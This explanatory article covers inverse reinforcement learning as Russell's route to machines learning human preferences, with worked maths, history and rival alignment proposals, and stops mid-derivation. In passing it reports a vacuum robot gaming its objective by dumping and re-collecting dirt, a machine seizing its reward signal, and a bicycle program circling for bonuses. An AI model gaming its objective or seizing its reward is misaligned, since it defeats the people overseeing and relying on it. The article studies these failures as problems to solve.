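# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human preferences from observed decisions

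## The claim that choices reveal goals, and the ideas behind it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out which goals would explain someone's behavior, and the name also covers the methods for solving it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and from 2014 he proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn what people want. He argued that people rarely manage to write down their goals completely and correctly, so a machine should learn them from what people do.

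Russell's usual illustration is a household robot that watches its owner in the morning. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 interview in Quanta Magazine, he described an owner who crawls out of bed, grinds "some brown round things" in a noisy machine, does something complicated with steam, hot water and milk, and then seems happy. The robot should learn from this that she values coffee in the morning. In an essay for the online magazine Edge the same year, he wrote that the robot learns that coffee is desirable "in some circumstances", while a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all circumstances.

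A robot that learns its owner wants coffee should help her get it, not want coffee itself. Russell made this point in the Edge essay, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, puts it more bluntly: "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" A robot that adopted her goals as its own would compete with her for coffee. The paper instead gives the robot one fixed objective, to do well by her goals, which it can pursue better as it learns what they are. IRL can help the robot learn what she wants, but the designer still has to give it the objective of helping her.

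### The morning routine as a decision problem

Researchers describe a story like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of choice over time, so that a program can solve it. A *state* is the situation at one moment: the owner in bed, the beans ground, the cup in her hand. An *action* is something she can do in a state, such as staying put or switching on the grinder. Transition probabilities, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, switching on the grinder nearly always produces ground coffee, but occasionally the grinder jams. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.

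Two more ingredients describe the owner. Her *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how good it is to her. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action she takes, or how likely each action is, in every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

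$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Suppose the owner gets a reward of $-1$ for the effort of grinding the beans, $-1$ for the effort of steaming the milk, $5$ for drinking the coffee, and $0$ for staying in bed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the routine is worth $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 5 = 2.15$, so she gets up and makes coffee. If she were much less patient, with $\gamma = 0.5$, it would be worth $-1 - 0.5 + 0.25 \times 5 = -0.25$, and she would stay in bed.

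Ordinary reinforcement learning solves this problem forwards. The system receives a reward function and a discount factor and learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards (Russell, 2022, *If We Succeed*). In the 2015 interview, Russell gave the example of DQN, a Google DeepMind program that received the score of an Atari game and learned to play in ways that raised it.

IRL reverses the roles of the reward function and the policy. The observer, meaning the machine or researcher that watches, starts with the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the person's policy, and has to find a reward function that would explain the policy. A lecture at McGill University (2024) defines the problem as recovering the reward function from the best policy and the transition model. In practice nobody has the whole policy, so the observer works from *demonstrations*,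 which are recorded sequences of situations and actions. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms, which covered both full policies and demonstrations and assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Economists already had a related task called "structural estimation", which fits a model of this kind to records of people's decisions, and Russell compared IRL to it in the Edge essay.

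In the coffee example, an observer who knows the two effort costs and the discount factor of 0.9, but not the value $r$ of the coffee, can also work backwards from the owner's choice. Getting up beats staying in bed only if $-1.9 + 0.81r > 0$, so if the owner gets up, $r$ must be more than about 2.35. The observer still can't tell whether the coffee is worth 3 units to her or 300, and Ng and Russell already identified this surplus of fitting reward functions as a key issue. The bound also depends on the observer's assumptions. If the observer had believed that $\gamma$ was 0.5, the same choice would have implied a value above 6.

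### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Imitating a person's actions can fail when her surroundings change, so it helps for a robot to infer her goals. If its owner always takes her mug from the left-hand cupboard, a robot that has copied her policy will keep reaching into that cupboard after she rearranges the kitchen, while one that has inferred she wanted a mug will look for where the mugs are now.

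Ng and Russell therefore called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Arora and Doshi make the same case in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They argue that even a slight change in the surroundings, such as in how noisy the results of actions are, can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function remains useful in a mildly different setting, such as one with additional states.

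Alexander's example is driving. An engineer writing a car's reward function by hand would have to list everything that matters, such as red lights, pavements and pedestrians, and give each item a weight, which means deciding exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Most drivers could name the items, but hardly anyone could state the weights. People's driving still expresses some set of weights, and IRL is meant to infer those weights from recordings.

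Another hope is that the machine will do better than the person who gave the demonstrations. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour only lets a machine mimic humans. To improve on them, the machine needs an account of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, which he thinks is the hard part of the problem.

The argument from transfer has a weakness, because a reward function is most useful in situations that nobody demonstrated, where the demonstrations also constrain it least. In the coffee example, the owner makes coffee whether the cup is worth 3 units or 300, so demonstrations in the kitchen can't distinguish the two values. The difference matters when the beans have run out, snow is falling, and the robot must decide whether to drive across town for more. For matching the expert at the demonstrated task, the exact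 function may hardly matter. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

### A weak reading and a strong one

People often summarize the idea behind IRL as the claim that every decision reveals a person's goals. The claim has a weak reading, that each choice is some evidence about the person's goals, and a strong reading, that the goals can be recovered from enough choices.

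The weak reading is easy to accept. If goals have any influence on what people do, then what people do carries information about their goals. Russell described the mechanics in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a podcast interview: the observer starts with a prior, a set of initial probabilities for the possible goals, and updates it with each piece of behaviour. In symbols,

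$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to two explanations. Either the owner likes coffee and makes it on eight mornings out of ten, or she makes it only for guests, on two mornings out of ten. Seeing her make one pot raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 80%. Seeing her make another the next day raises it to about 94%.

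A third explanation is that she dislikes the taste and drinks coffee for the caffeine, also on eight mornings out of ten. Observing more of the same mornings cannot distinguish this from liking the taste, because both explanations predict the same choices. Observing a single morning when caffeine tablets are also on the counter might. So more data alone is not enough to get from the weak reading to the strong one. The strong reading also requires that she face choices that distinguish her possible goals, and that any two goals that differ in a way that matters would lead to different choices in some situation.

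Christiano's idealized version of the strong reading assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy" goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considered it wide open. He accepted that inference works in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right, such as driving from one place to another. He thought designing a city was probably not such a domain.

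Russell's statements are closer to the weak reading. In the 2015 interview he hoped to prove that a machine would "get" most human values "to the extent that our values are revealed in our behavior", and he expected it to miss some parts of them. A year later, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he wrote that people's actions "do not always reflect their values". When he later set out three principles for beneficial machines, he made behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences, but this leaves open how much information behaviour provides. He also counts a very wide range of things as evidence, including books, films, the web and, according to slides of his that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, even the state in which people's past choices have left the world. For example, a robot that had never seen the owner get up could learn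 something from a worn coffee grinder at the front of the shelf.

Readers have still taken Russell to mean the strong version. One discussion of this followed *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal on the forum LessWrong. A researcher defending the work of Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, denied that anyone there planned to run IRL "to get the one true utility function". The researcher complained of often having to argue against this impression, and another commenter replied that Russell still gave it.

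### The assumptions

Getting from "some evidence" to "enough to act on" takes five core assumptions:

1. The person has a stable reward function.
2. She acts roughly so as to maximise it.
3. The observer knows her options, her beliefs and her surroundings.
4. What the observer learns carries over to new settings.
5. Being watched does not change what she does.

The weak reading holds even when these assumptions fail, since a choice made in confusion or under a false belief is still evidence of something. The strong reading holds only if all five assumptions are true, or if the observer correctly accounts for how each one fails. An observer who relies on a false assumption is in the worst position, because more data will make them more confident of a wrong answer.

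People's preferences often change in ordinary life. A woman who has drunk two cups of coffee a day for years becomes pregnant and cannot stand the smell, and the robot's long record of her choices now describes tastes she no longer has. The basic mathematics doesn't account for such changes. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the parameters of the reward function are static by definition. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell named changing preferences as one of two major challenges.

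The other challenge he named was that behaviour is far from rational. Someone who wants to exercise before work silences the alarm five mornings running. She may prefer sleep, or she may fail each morning to do what she prefers, and her observed behaviour is the same either way. Weakness of will is only part of the problem. Russell estimates that travelling to a conference to give a talk takes about 1.3 billion physical actions, and a lifetime roughly 20 trillion. Nobody optimises over sequences that long. People plan in steps such as "book a flight" and "take a taxi" and fill in the details later, so even a determined person only approximates the maximiser in the model.

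An observer's knowledge of the owner's situation can matter as much as her actions. If she drinks coffee one afternoon because the tea tin is empty, a robot that cannot see into the tin records a preference for coffee over tea. On the podcast, Russell gave the example of a person who presses some buttons at a cash machine and takes the money. Almost everyone would see a withdrawal, but the person might be stealing with a secret code or acting in a film. An observer who saw the camera crew would know it was a film. Programs also have to turn raw observations into a record of what the person did and what else they could have done, a difficulty that people barely notice. *IRL in General Environments* observes that researchers often leave open how to do this. With a video of the owner, for example, someone has to decide which pixels amount to "making coffee" and what she could have done instead.

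A robot that learns from a demonstration may infer a rule that fails in a new setting. In Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, a two-armed robot observed a person placing a fork to the left of a plate. According to a 2020 article in Quanta Magazine, the robot could not at first determine whether forks belong to the left of plates or at that particular spot on the table. Both rules fit the demonstration, but the second would put the fork in the wrong place if the plate moved. Niekum's algorithms resolved the ambiguity after a few more demonstrations, which had to include cases where the two rules would put the fork in different places.

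People may act differently when they know they are being observed. An owner who knows that the robot is recording her choices may skip her third cup of coffee. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes standard IRL as implicitly assuming that the robot is passive and that the person acts as though it had nothing to learn. The data are not necessarily worse when this assumption fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach anyone to make coffee. A helpful owner would slow down, explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies. A review article, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions for robotics and control* (2021), reports that IRL algorithms can benefit when people act in order to show what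 they are doing. But an observer that mistook the demonstration for her ordinary routine could infer a preference she doesn't have, such as a liking for opening cupboards.

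## How the idea was put forward, from 1998 to 2019

### Forerunners in economics and control theory

Economists were inferring preferences from choices sixty years before Russell posed the problem for machines. In 1938 Paul Samuelson introduced an approach called revealed preference, which requires only that a person's choices be consistent. If a shopper buys coffee when she could have afforded tea, she has revealed a preference for coffee. If she then buys tea the next week when she could still afford coffee, her choices are inconsistent, because no fixed ranking that puts one drink above the other explains both purchases.

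The test needs only a record of what she bought and what she could have bought, but it treats each purchase on its own. The owner in the coffee example dislikes grinding beans but does it to get a cup of coffee several steps later. Russell accounted for this in his Edge essay, where he described IRL as "the sequential form of preference elicitation".

Control engineers, who design the rules by which an autopilot or a thermostat corrects its errors, studied the sequential problem in the 1960s. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from a policy known to be optimal and, in some simple cases, worked out which criterion it optimised. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, looked for every measure of success under which a given control rule is best. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single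 control and quadratic costs.

A small case shows what such an answer looks like. Suppose a helmsman is a distance $x$ off course and steers back at a rate $u$, so that $\dot{x} = u$, and she minimises

$$\int_0^\infty \left(q x^2 + r u^2\right) dt$$

where $q$ is the weight she puts on being off course and $r$ the weight she puts on effort. Her best rule is $u = -\sqrt{q/r}\,x$. If an observer sees her steer by $u = -2x$, then $q/r = 4$, so she weighs squared error four times as heavily as squared effort. Weights of 4 and 1 produce exactly the same steering as weights of 400 and 100, which is one reason to ask, as Kalman did, for all the indices and not for the index.

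Researchers under contract to NASA then applied the inverse problem to people working controls by hand, assuming that a human operator tries to optimise. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes IRL from inverse optimal control by describing the latter as learning a function from states to actions. Kalman's statement of the problem is closer to IRL than this description suggests, since he wanted to find the criterion behind the actions.

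The economist John Rust applied the method to a real person's decisions in 1987. Harold Zurcher managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide when to replace each bus's engine, weighing the waste of replacing a working engine against the risk of a breakdown. Rust modeled this as a Markov decision process and used the company's records to estimate the costs that would explain Zurcher's decisions, while allowing for factors that Zurcher could see but the records omitted. Russell later compared IRL to this approach, called "structural estimation."

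### Bees, songbirds and helicopters

Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), a three-page abstract for a conference on the theory of machine learning. According to Arora and Doshi's survey, he suggested that IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify directly. Later accounts of the abstract do not list AI safety among his motives.

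Ng and Russell did not mention this use two years later either. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* named two others: learning skilled behaviour from an expert ("apprenticeship learning") and finding out which reward function "a natural system" is optimising. The McGill University lecture lists foraging bees and singing birds as their examples of natural systems. A biologist who models a bee as a reward maximiser has to say what the reward is. Nectar is the obvious candidate, but the bee may also weigh it against distance, wind and predators, and the biologist has to infer those weights from the bee's behaviour.

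Apprenticeship learning attracted most of the attention at first. Abbeel and Ng's motivating example in 2004 was driving. Arora and Doshi credit work on a helicopter with making the field more widely known. Researchers applied IRL to recordings of an expert pilot to learn the pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the result until it could perform advanced manoeuvres. Other groups used IRL to predict taxi routes and pedestrians' movements.

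In one application in their survey, an intruder learns the preferences and route of patrolling guards to slip past them. IRL is as useful to the intruder as it would be to a helper, so Russell's household robot also needs the objective of helping its owner.

### From research tool to safety proposal

Russell was asking what would happen if AI succeeded before he began working on IRL. The first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" He told Quanta Magazine in 2015 that he included it because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about the question. He often quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

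Russell connected his two interests in 2014, according to the account he gave Quanta Magazine about five years later. While on sabbatical in Paris, he was on his way to a choir rehearsal when it struck him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". This left open how a machine could know what would improve that experience. A few months later, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, he discussed IRL with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* came out that year. Russell realised that machines unsure of what people prefer could use some form of IRL to find out.

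In January 2015 he drafted the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for funding that came partly from Elon Musk.

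The research agenda attached to the letter discusses IRL, though the letter itself does not. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, first drafted by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) with input from many others, distinguishes *verification*, which is proving that a system meets its specification, from *validity*, which is ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not also do things nobody wants. In its example of a validity failure, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The paper argues that giving a machine rewards as it runs does not solve this problem, because a capable enough machine might seize control of the reward signal. It therefore calls for systems that learn values while running, and says that IRL "may offer a viable approach".

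Russell made the fuller case in Edge the same year. He objected to the common practice in AI, economics and statistics of treating the goal as given from outside. He argued that if a machine makes excellent decisions in pursuit of a foolish goal, people should blame the machine for the goal, as they would blame a person. He then gave five reasons to think that machines could learn better goals.

His main reason was the amount of evidence. People have written about, filmed or directly observed a vast number of human actions, and have also recorded their attitudes to those actions. He compared this to customary international law, which is based on what states habitually do when they believe they are obliged to do it. He added that machines could pool what they learn, to the extent that people share values.

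He also expected commercial pressure to help, because customers would abandon domestic robots if one cooked the family cat. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that customers would notice, but commercial pressure offers much less protection against a machine that satisfies its buyers while harming other people, or whose mistakes take decades to show.

His boldest reason was that learning human values did not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. However, a wrong theory of someone's values can be harder to detect than a wrong theory of the weather, which soon produces bad forecasts. A machine that mistakes its owner's need for caffeine for a love of coffee may predict what she does each morning perfectly for years.

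Finally, he thought that a risk-averse machine that began very uncertain about human values would talk with people at length and explore their literature and history before it did anything serious. His proposal therefore involved more than silent observation from the start, and this last reason already contained most of the ideas he would soon turn into principles.

### The three principles and their changing words

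By 2016 Russell had condensed the proposal into three principles. In the version he gave Scientific American that June, a machine must have no purpose except to realise human values, must start out uncertain about what those values are, and must be able to learn about them by observing people's choices. He meant the principles to guide the people who design machines, not to be programmed in as rules.

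The principles depend on one another. A machine that cared about human values but was certain it knew them would have no reason to listen to anyone, and an uncertain machine with no means of learning would stay uncertain. Russell argued that uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, since they would do so only to prevent something contrary to their values. His group developed this idea in what they later called assistance games, where a person and a machine both pursue the person's goals but only the person knows what they are.

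In the same year, Russell and colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a five-year grant of about $5.6 million that the Open Philanthropy Project had recommended. Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, restates the principles and presents IRL as a possible basis for learning what people want.

The principle about evidence changed most. In Scientific American it was a requirement on the machine's abilities, and a designer could meet it while also giving the machine values from elsewhere. Russell's 2016 slides, *AI*, instead made a claim about the evidence: "The best source of information about human values is human behavior". Someone could dispute that claim by showing that interviews or brain measurements more accurately predict what people value than their choices do, and a machine could use those sources as well. The book changes "best"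 to "ultimate". Under that wording, a machine may learn from a novel, a survey or another machine, but whatever it learns about people's preferences has to trace back to something people did.

Whether this is a stronger claim depends on what counts as behaviour, and the book counts any choice between options, including answering a question or writing a novel. Russell therefore no longer has to argue that watching people is better than asking them, which makes the principle easier to defend but less informative about how to build anything. Even so, a machine that follows the principle cannot discover a preference that would never affect any choice, including what the person says about it. A designer also cannot use a moral theory to settle what people want unless the theory itself rests on evidence about people. Russell calls behaviour a source of information about preferences, but he does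 not say that preferences are only patterns of choice. A person's behaviour can therefore conflict with their preferences, as it does when they make a mistake.

In the book, he also replaced "values" with "preferences" throughout. In the Edge essay he had written of "the broad system of human values" and predicted that moral philosophy would become a key industry. "Values" suggests ideals that people share and would defend. "Preferences", as the book uses the word, cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, from choosing coffee over tea to views on justice. The change removes the impression that engineers would have to decide which morality is correct before building anything.

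The change creates a problem, because some preferences are harmful. In Scientific American, Russell had written that some people are "just plain evil" and that machines should neither help nor emulate them. A machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences needs another reason to exclude an evil person's preferences. When Quanta Magazine raised the problem, Russell's gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. That may be right, but the programmers would then have to decide which preferences are harmful, which they cannot learn from behaviour alone.

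Preferences also change more easily than ideals do, and changing them might be easier for a machine than satisfying them. Russell answered that machines could learn *meta-preferences*, meaning people's preferences about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. For example, someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera from a friend but object to getting it from a recommendation algorithm.

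Some reviewers of the book doubted that machines would need this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the New York Times that a truly intelligent machine would have common sense and social judgement, because general intelligence is impossible without them. Russell had already written in Edge that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. They disagree over whether a machine that understood what people value would act on those values. The example of the intruder who studies the guards shows that it need not in a narrow case, but Mitchell's argument was about general intelligence.

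### Rival proposals

IRL was one of many candidates. A map of the field by the Future of Life Institute lists it alongside classical computational ethics, methods for eliciting values, and imitating people.

The oldest approach was to write values in by hand, which lets people read a rule and argue about it before the machine runs. In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggested that, in the near term, engineers and ethicists work together on simplified rules for a self-driving car's critical decisions. They doubted that handwritten rules would work for a machine acting across many domains. Even translating a body of law literally into a utility function was far beyond anyone's ability, they wrote, and the result would work badly anyway because legislators expect people to apply laws flexibly, case by case.

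Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* in 2004. He argued that a machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those improved wishes agree. In the case of the woman who silences her alarm every morning, the machine would go by what she would want on reflection rather than what she does half asleep. But nobody can observe the improved version of her, so the machine would have to predict those wishes from the actual woman, using much the same evidence as IRL. Yudkowsky had no worked-out procedure for doing this. His proposal is mainly about which wishes should count, so someone could accept it and still use IRL to gather the evidence.

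Bostrom's account of *value learning*, in *Superintelligence*, is the closest to Russell's. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to realise the values described on a piece of paper in a sealed envelope. The AI cannot read the paper, but it can form hypotheses about what is on it, act on its best estimate and look for further evidence. Its goal does not change as its estimate improves. Russell's first two principles have the same structure, with human values in place of the envelope's contents. Russell also specified a source of evidence, human behaviour, and identified a field that already had algorithms for learning from it.

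Paul Christiano's *approval-directed agents*, described in 2014, avoid inferring long-term goals. The machine estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. A household robot of this kind would need to predict whether its owner would approve of its switching on the coffee grinder now, but not to know why she wants coffee. Mistakes should show up sooner because the overseer's judgement applies to each action rather than to a goal pursued for years. But the machine can do only as well as the overseer can judge, so a good plan that she would not recognise as good gets a low rating. Christiano later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also relies on people's judgements of what a machine does.

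Other researchers put less weight on getting the goal right. Taylor (2016) and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed eight areas of research and named two main obstacles: specifying the right objective, where IRL would help, and designing systems that avoid serious side effects even when their objective is somewhat wrong. Russell insists that machines should be uncertain about their objectives, which partly addresses the second obstacle because an uncertain machine has reason to check before it acts.

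### What Russell conceded from the start

Russell said in the Edge essay that he did not think the problem was easy in practice. He described people as "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and said their values vary from region to region. In the 2016 slides, he added that people are nasty, computationally limited, and different from one another.

The same slides express more confidence about the mathematics, describing algorithms and theorems for "probably approximately aligned learning" as "already in place". The phrase adapts *probably approximately correct* learning, the standard term for guarantees that a learning program will very likely end up nearly right. Russell and his co-drafters had been more cautious about such guarantees in general in the research agenda, noting that most hold only in somewhat unrealistic settings and require prohibitively large samples even there. They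 also pointed out that a proof about a machine has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour meets these requirements". For a machine that learns from people, the assumptions include a model of how people choose, so a proof that assumes people are rational does not guarantee how the machine will behave with people as Russell describes them.

Russell left open the question of how accurately a machine must learn human values. A domestic robot can misunderstand a few details of its owner's values and do little harm. Russell told Quanta Magazine that a machine that had "got the basics right" should be provably unable to do great damage, but he did not know whether this would hold as machines became more intelligent, or whether each advance would require a more exact account of human values. In Edge he described the same doubt as a risk, saying that nobody yet understood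 how much more harm small errors would do as machines became more capable.

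## What a perfect decision maker's behaviour reveals

Russell conceded that people are imperfect decision makers, but IRL has limits even when the person being observed makes no mistakes. Suppose a person always takes the best action for her goals, and the observer knows her whole policy, her options, the transition probabilities and her discount factor. If something about her goals is still unclear, neither watching her for longer nor a better theory of human error will resolve it. This is the problem of *identifiability*, or whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function or one class of equivalent ones.

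### The condition a reward has to meet

For a finite number of states, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. The reward depends only on the state, so $R$ is a column of numbers with one entry per state. To keep the notation short, $a_1$ denotes whichever action the person takes in each state, so it might mean grinding beans in one state and pouring milk in another. Each action $a$ has a table $P_a$, whose row for state $s$ lists the probability of landing in each state after taking $a$ in $s$.

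Let $V(s)$ be the expected total of discounted rewards for someone who starts in $s$ and always takes $a_1$. That total is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever she lands next:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any column of numbers unchanged. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1. It equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, with one term for each step into the future, so multiplying $R$ by it adds up all the rewards to come.

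Now let her depart from her policy once, by taking some other action $a$ in state $s$, and then return to $a_1$ for good. This is worth

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, V(s')$$

A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure of this kind would pay. Songhwai Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the remaining steps. She receives $R(s)$ whatever she does next, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves $P_{a_1}V \geq P_a V$ in every state. Substituting the expression for $V$ gives the condition:

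$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \qquad \text{for every other action } a$$

The right-hand part turns rewards into long-run values, and the left-hand part compares where $a_1$ leads with where $a$ leads. There is one inequality for each pair of state and alternative action, and a reward function makes the policy optimal if and only if it satisfies all of them. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, says the condition makes the policy the *only* optimal one, but that would require a strict inequality, since $\geq$ allows ties.

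Setting $R = 0$ makes every entry on the left-hand side zero, so the inequality holds for any policy in any environment. Intuitively, someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. A reward that is equal in every state also satisfies the inequality for any policy. And if some $R$ satisfies it, so does $2R$ or $100R$, because multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves the inequality.

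### Two rooms

Suppose a person spends each step in room A or room B, and at each step she may stay or switch for free. Her discount factor is 0.9. She always goes to B and stays there. Let $a_1$ be "be in B next" and $a_2$ be "be in A next". Then

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (I - 0.9\,P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

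So $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$ and $V(B) = 10R(B)$. Both rows of the condition require $V(B) - V(A) \geq 0$, which simplifies to $R(B) \geq R(A)$. However long an observer watched her, they would learn only that she likes B at least as much as A, not how much more she likes it.

Now suppose that the door between the rooms starts to charge 1 for each passage, in the same units as her rewards, and a robot has to advise her while she is in A. Staying in A for good is worth $10R(A)$. Moving to B is worth $R(A) - 1 + 9R(B)$. The move pays only if

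$$9 \times \big(R(B) - R(A)\big) > 1$$

If the gap between the rooms is 0.05, moving gains her 0.45 but carries a penalty of 1, so she should stay. If the gap is 1, she gains 9 and should go. Both gaps fit everything the robot saw when using the door carried no penalty, so the robot can't work out from those observations whether to advise her to move.

### Choosing one reward from many

Ng and Russell dealt with the surplus by adding rules of thumb for which fitting reward to prefer. They wanted a reward under which the person's own action beats the next best action by as much as possible, and they wanted it to be simple. As Fischer sets it out, their programme maximises

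$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1} \Big\{ \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \Big\} \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the condition above and to a cap, $|R(s)| \leq R_{\max}$. Without the cap, the programme could make the differences as large as it liked by scaling up $R$. The term with $\lambda$ charges for every unit of reward or punishment, which pushes the reward in most states to zero. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. If $\lambda$ passes a certain threshold, the penalty swamps everything else and the answer collapses to $R = 0$, so Fischer suggests setting $\lambda$ just below the threshold to get the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere.

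In the two rooms, the programme maximises $2\big(R(B) - R(A)\big) - \lambda\big(|R(A)| + |R(B)|\big)$. For any $\lambda$ below 2, the answer is $R(B) = R_{\max}$ and $R(A) = -R_{\max}$. With a cap of 1, the gap is 2, and the robot advises her to pay at the door. With a cap of 0.05, the gap is 0.1, and the robot advises her to stay put. The advice therefore depends entirely on the cap, which the programmer picked. It is sensible to look for the reward that explains her choice most strongly, but people also make choices they hardly care about.

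Most real problems have too many states to list their rewards in a table, so Ng and Russell also wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known *features*, $R(s) = \alpha_1 \phi_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_d \phi_d(s)$, where each $\phi_i$ measures one thing about the state, such as a car's speed. The observer then only has to find the weights. However, there may be no weights, other than all zeros, that make the policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore allowed rewards that break the optimality condition but penalised them, counting each unit by which the person's action falls short double. Fischer notes that they chose the factor of 2 by rule of thumb.

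When Ng and Russell's program has only demonstrations to learn from, it estimates how much of each feature the person collects, discounting later steps, and does the same for a randomly chosen policy that it runs in simulation. It then picks reward weights for the features that make the person's behaviour look as much better than that policy as possible, works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies for comparison and repeats the process. Each added policy does well under the latest weights, so the next weights have to account for why the person didn't act that way. The loop stops when somebody judges the reward satisfactory.

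Ng and Russell tested the method in small simulations where they knew the true reward. One was a 5 by 5 grid in which a single square carried a reward. The Gradient reproduces the result that a larger penalty gave a simpler recovered reward. A rule that prefers few non-zero rewards suits a grid with only one, so this test is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a person who cares slightly about many things. The other test was mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Fischer reports that after a few rounds the method returned a reward very close to the true one, but he gives no measure of the error.

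### Liking to be there and liking to arrive

So far the reward has depended only on the state. Far more rewards fit the observed behaviour if the reward may also depend on the action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can always assign a positive reward to whatever the person does in each state and zero to everything else. Under that reward, the coffee drinker enjoys each step of her routine for its own sake.

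Ng, Harada and Russell had already found a subtler family of alternatives while working on a different problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Engineers often speed up ordinary reinforcement learning by *shaping*, which means adding small bonuses for progress, but these bonuses can teach the wrong behaviour. When Randløv and Alstrøm taught a program to ride a bicycle in 1998, they rewarded it for heading towards the goal, and it learned to ride in circles to keep collecting the bonus. Ng and his colleagues asked which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged.

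Their answer was to give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and to pay a bonus on each move from $s$ to $s'$ of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

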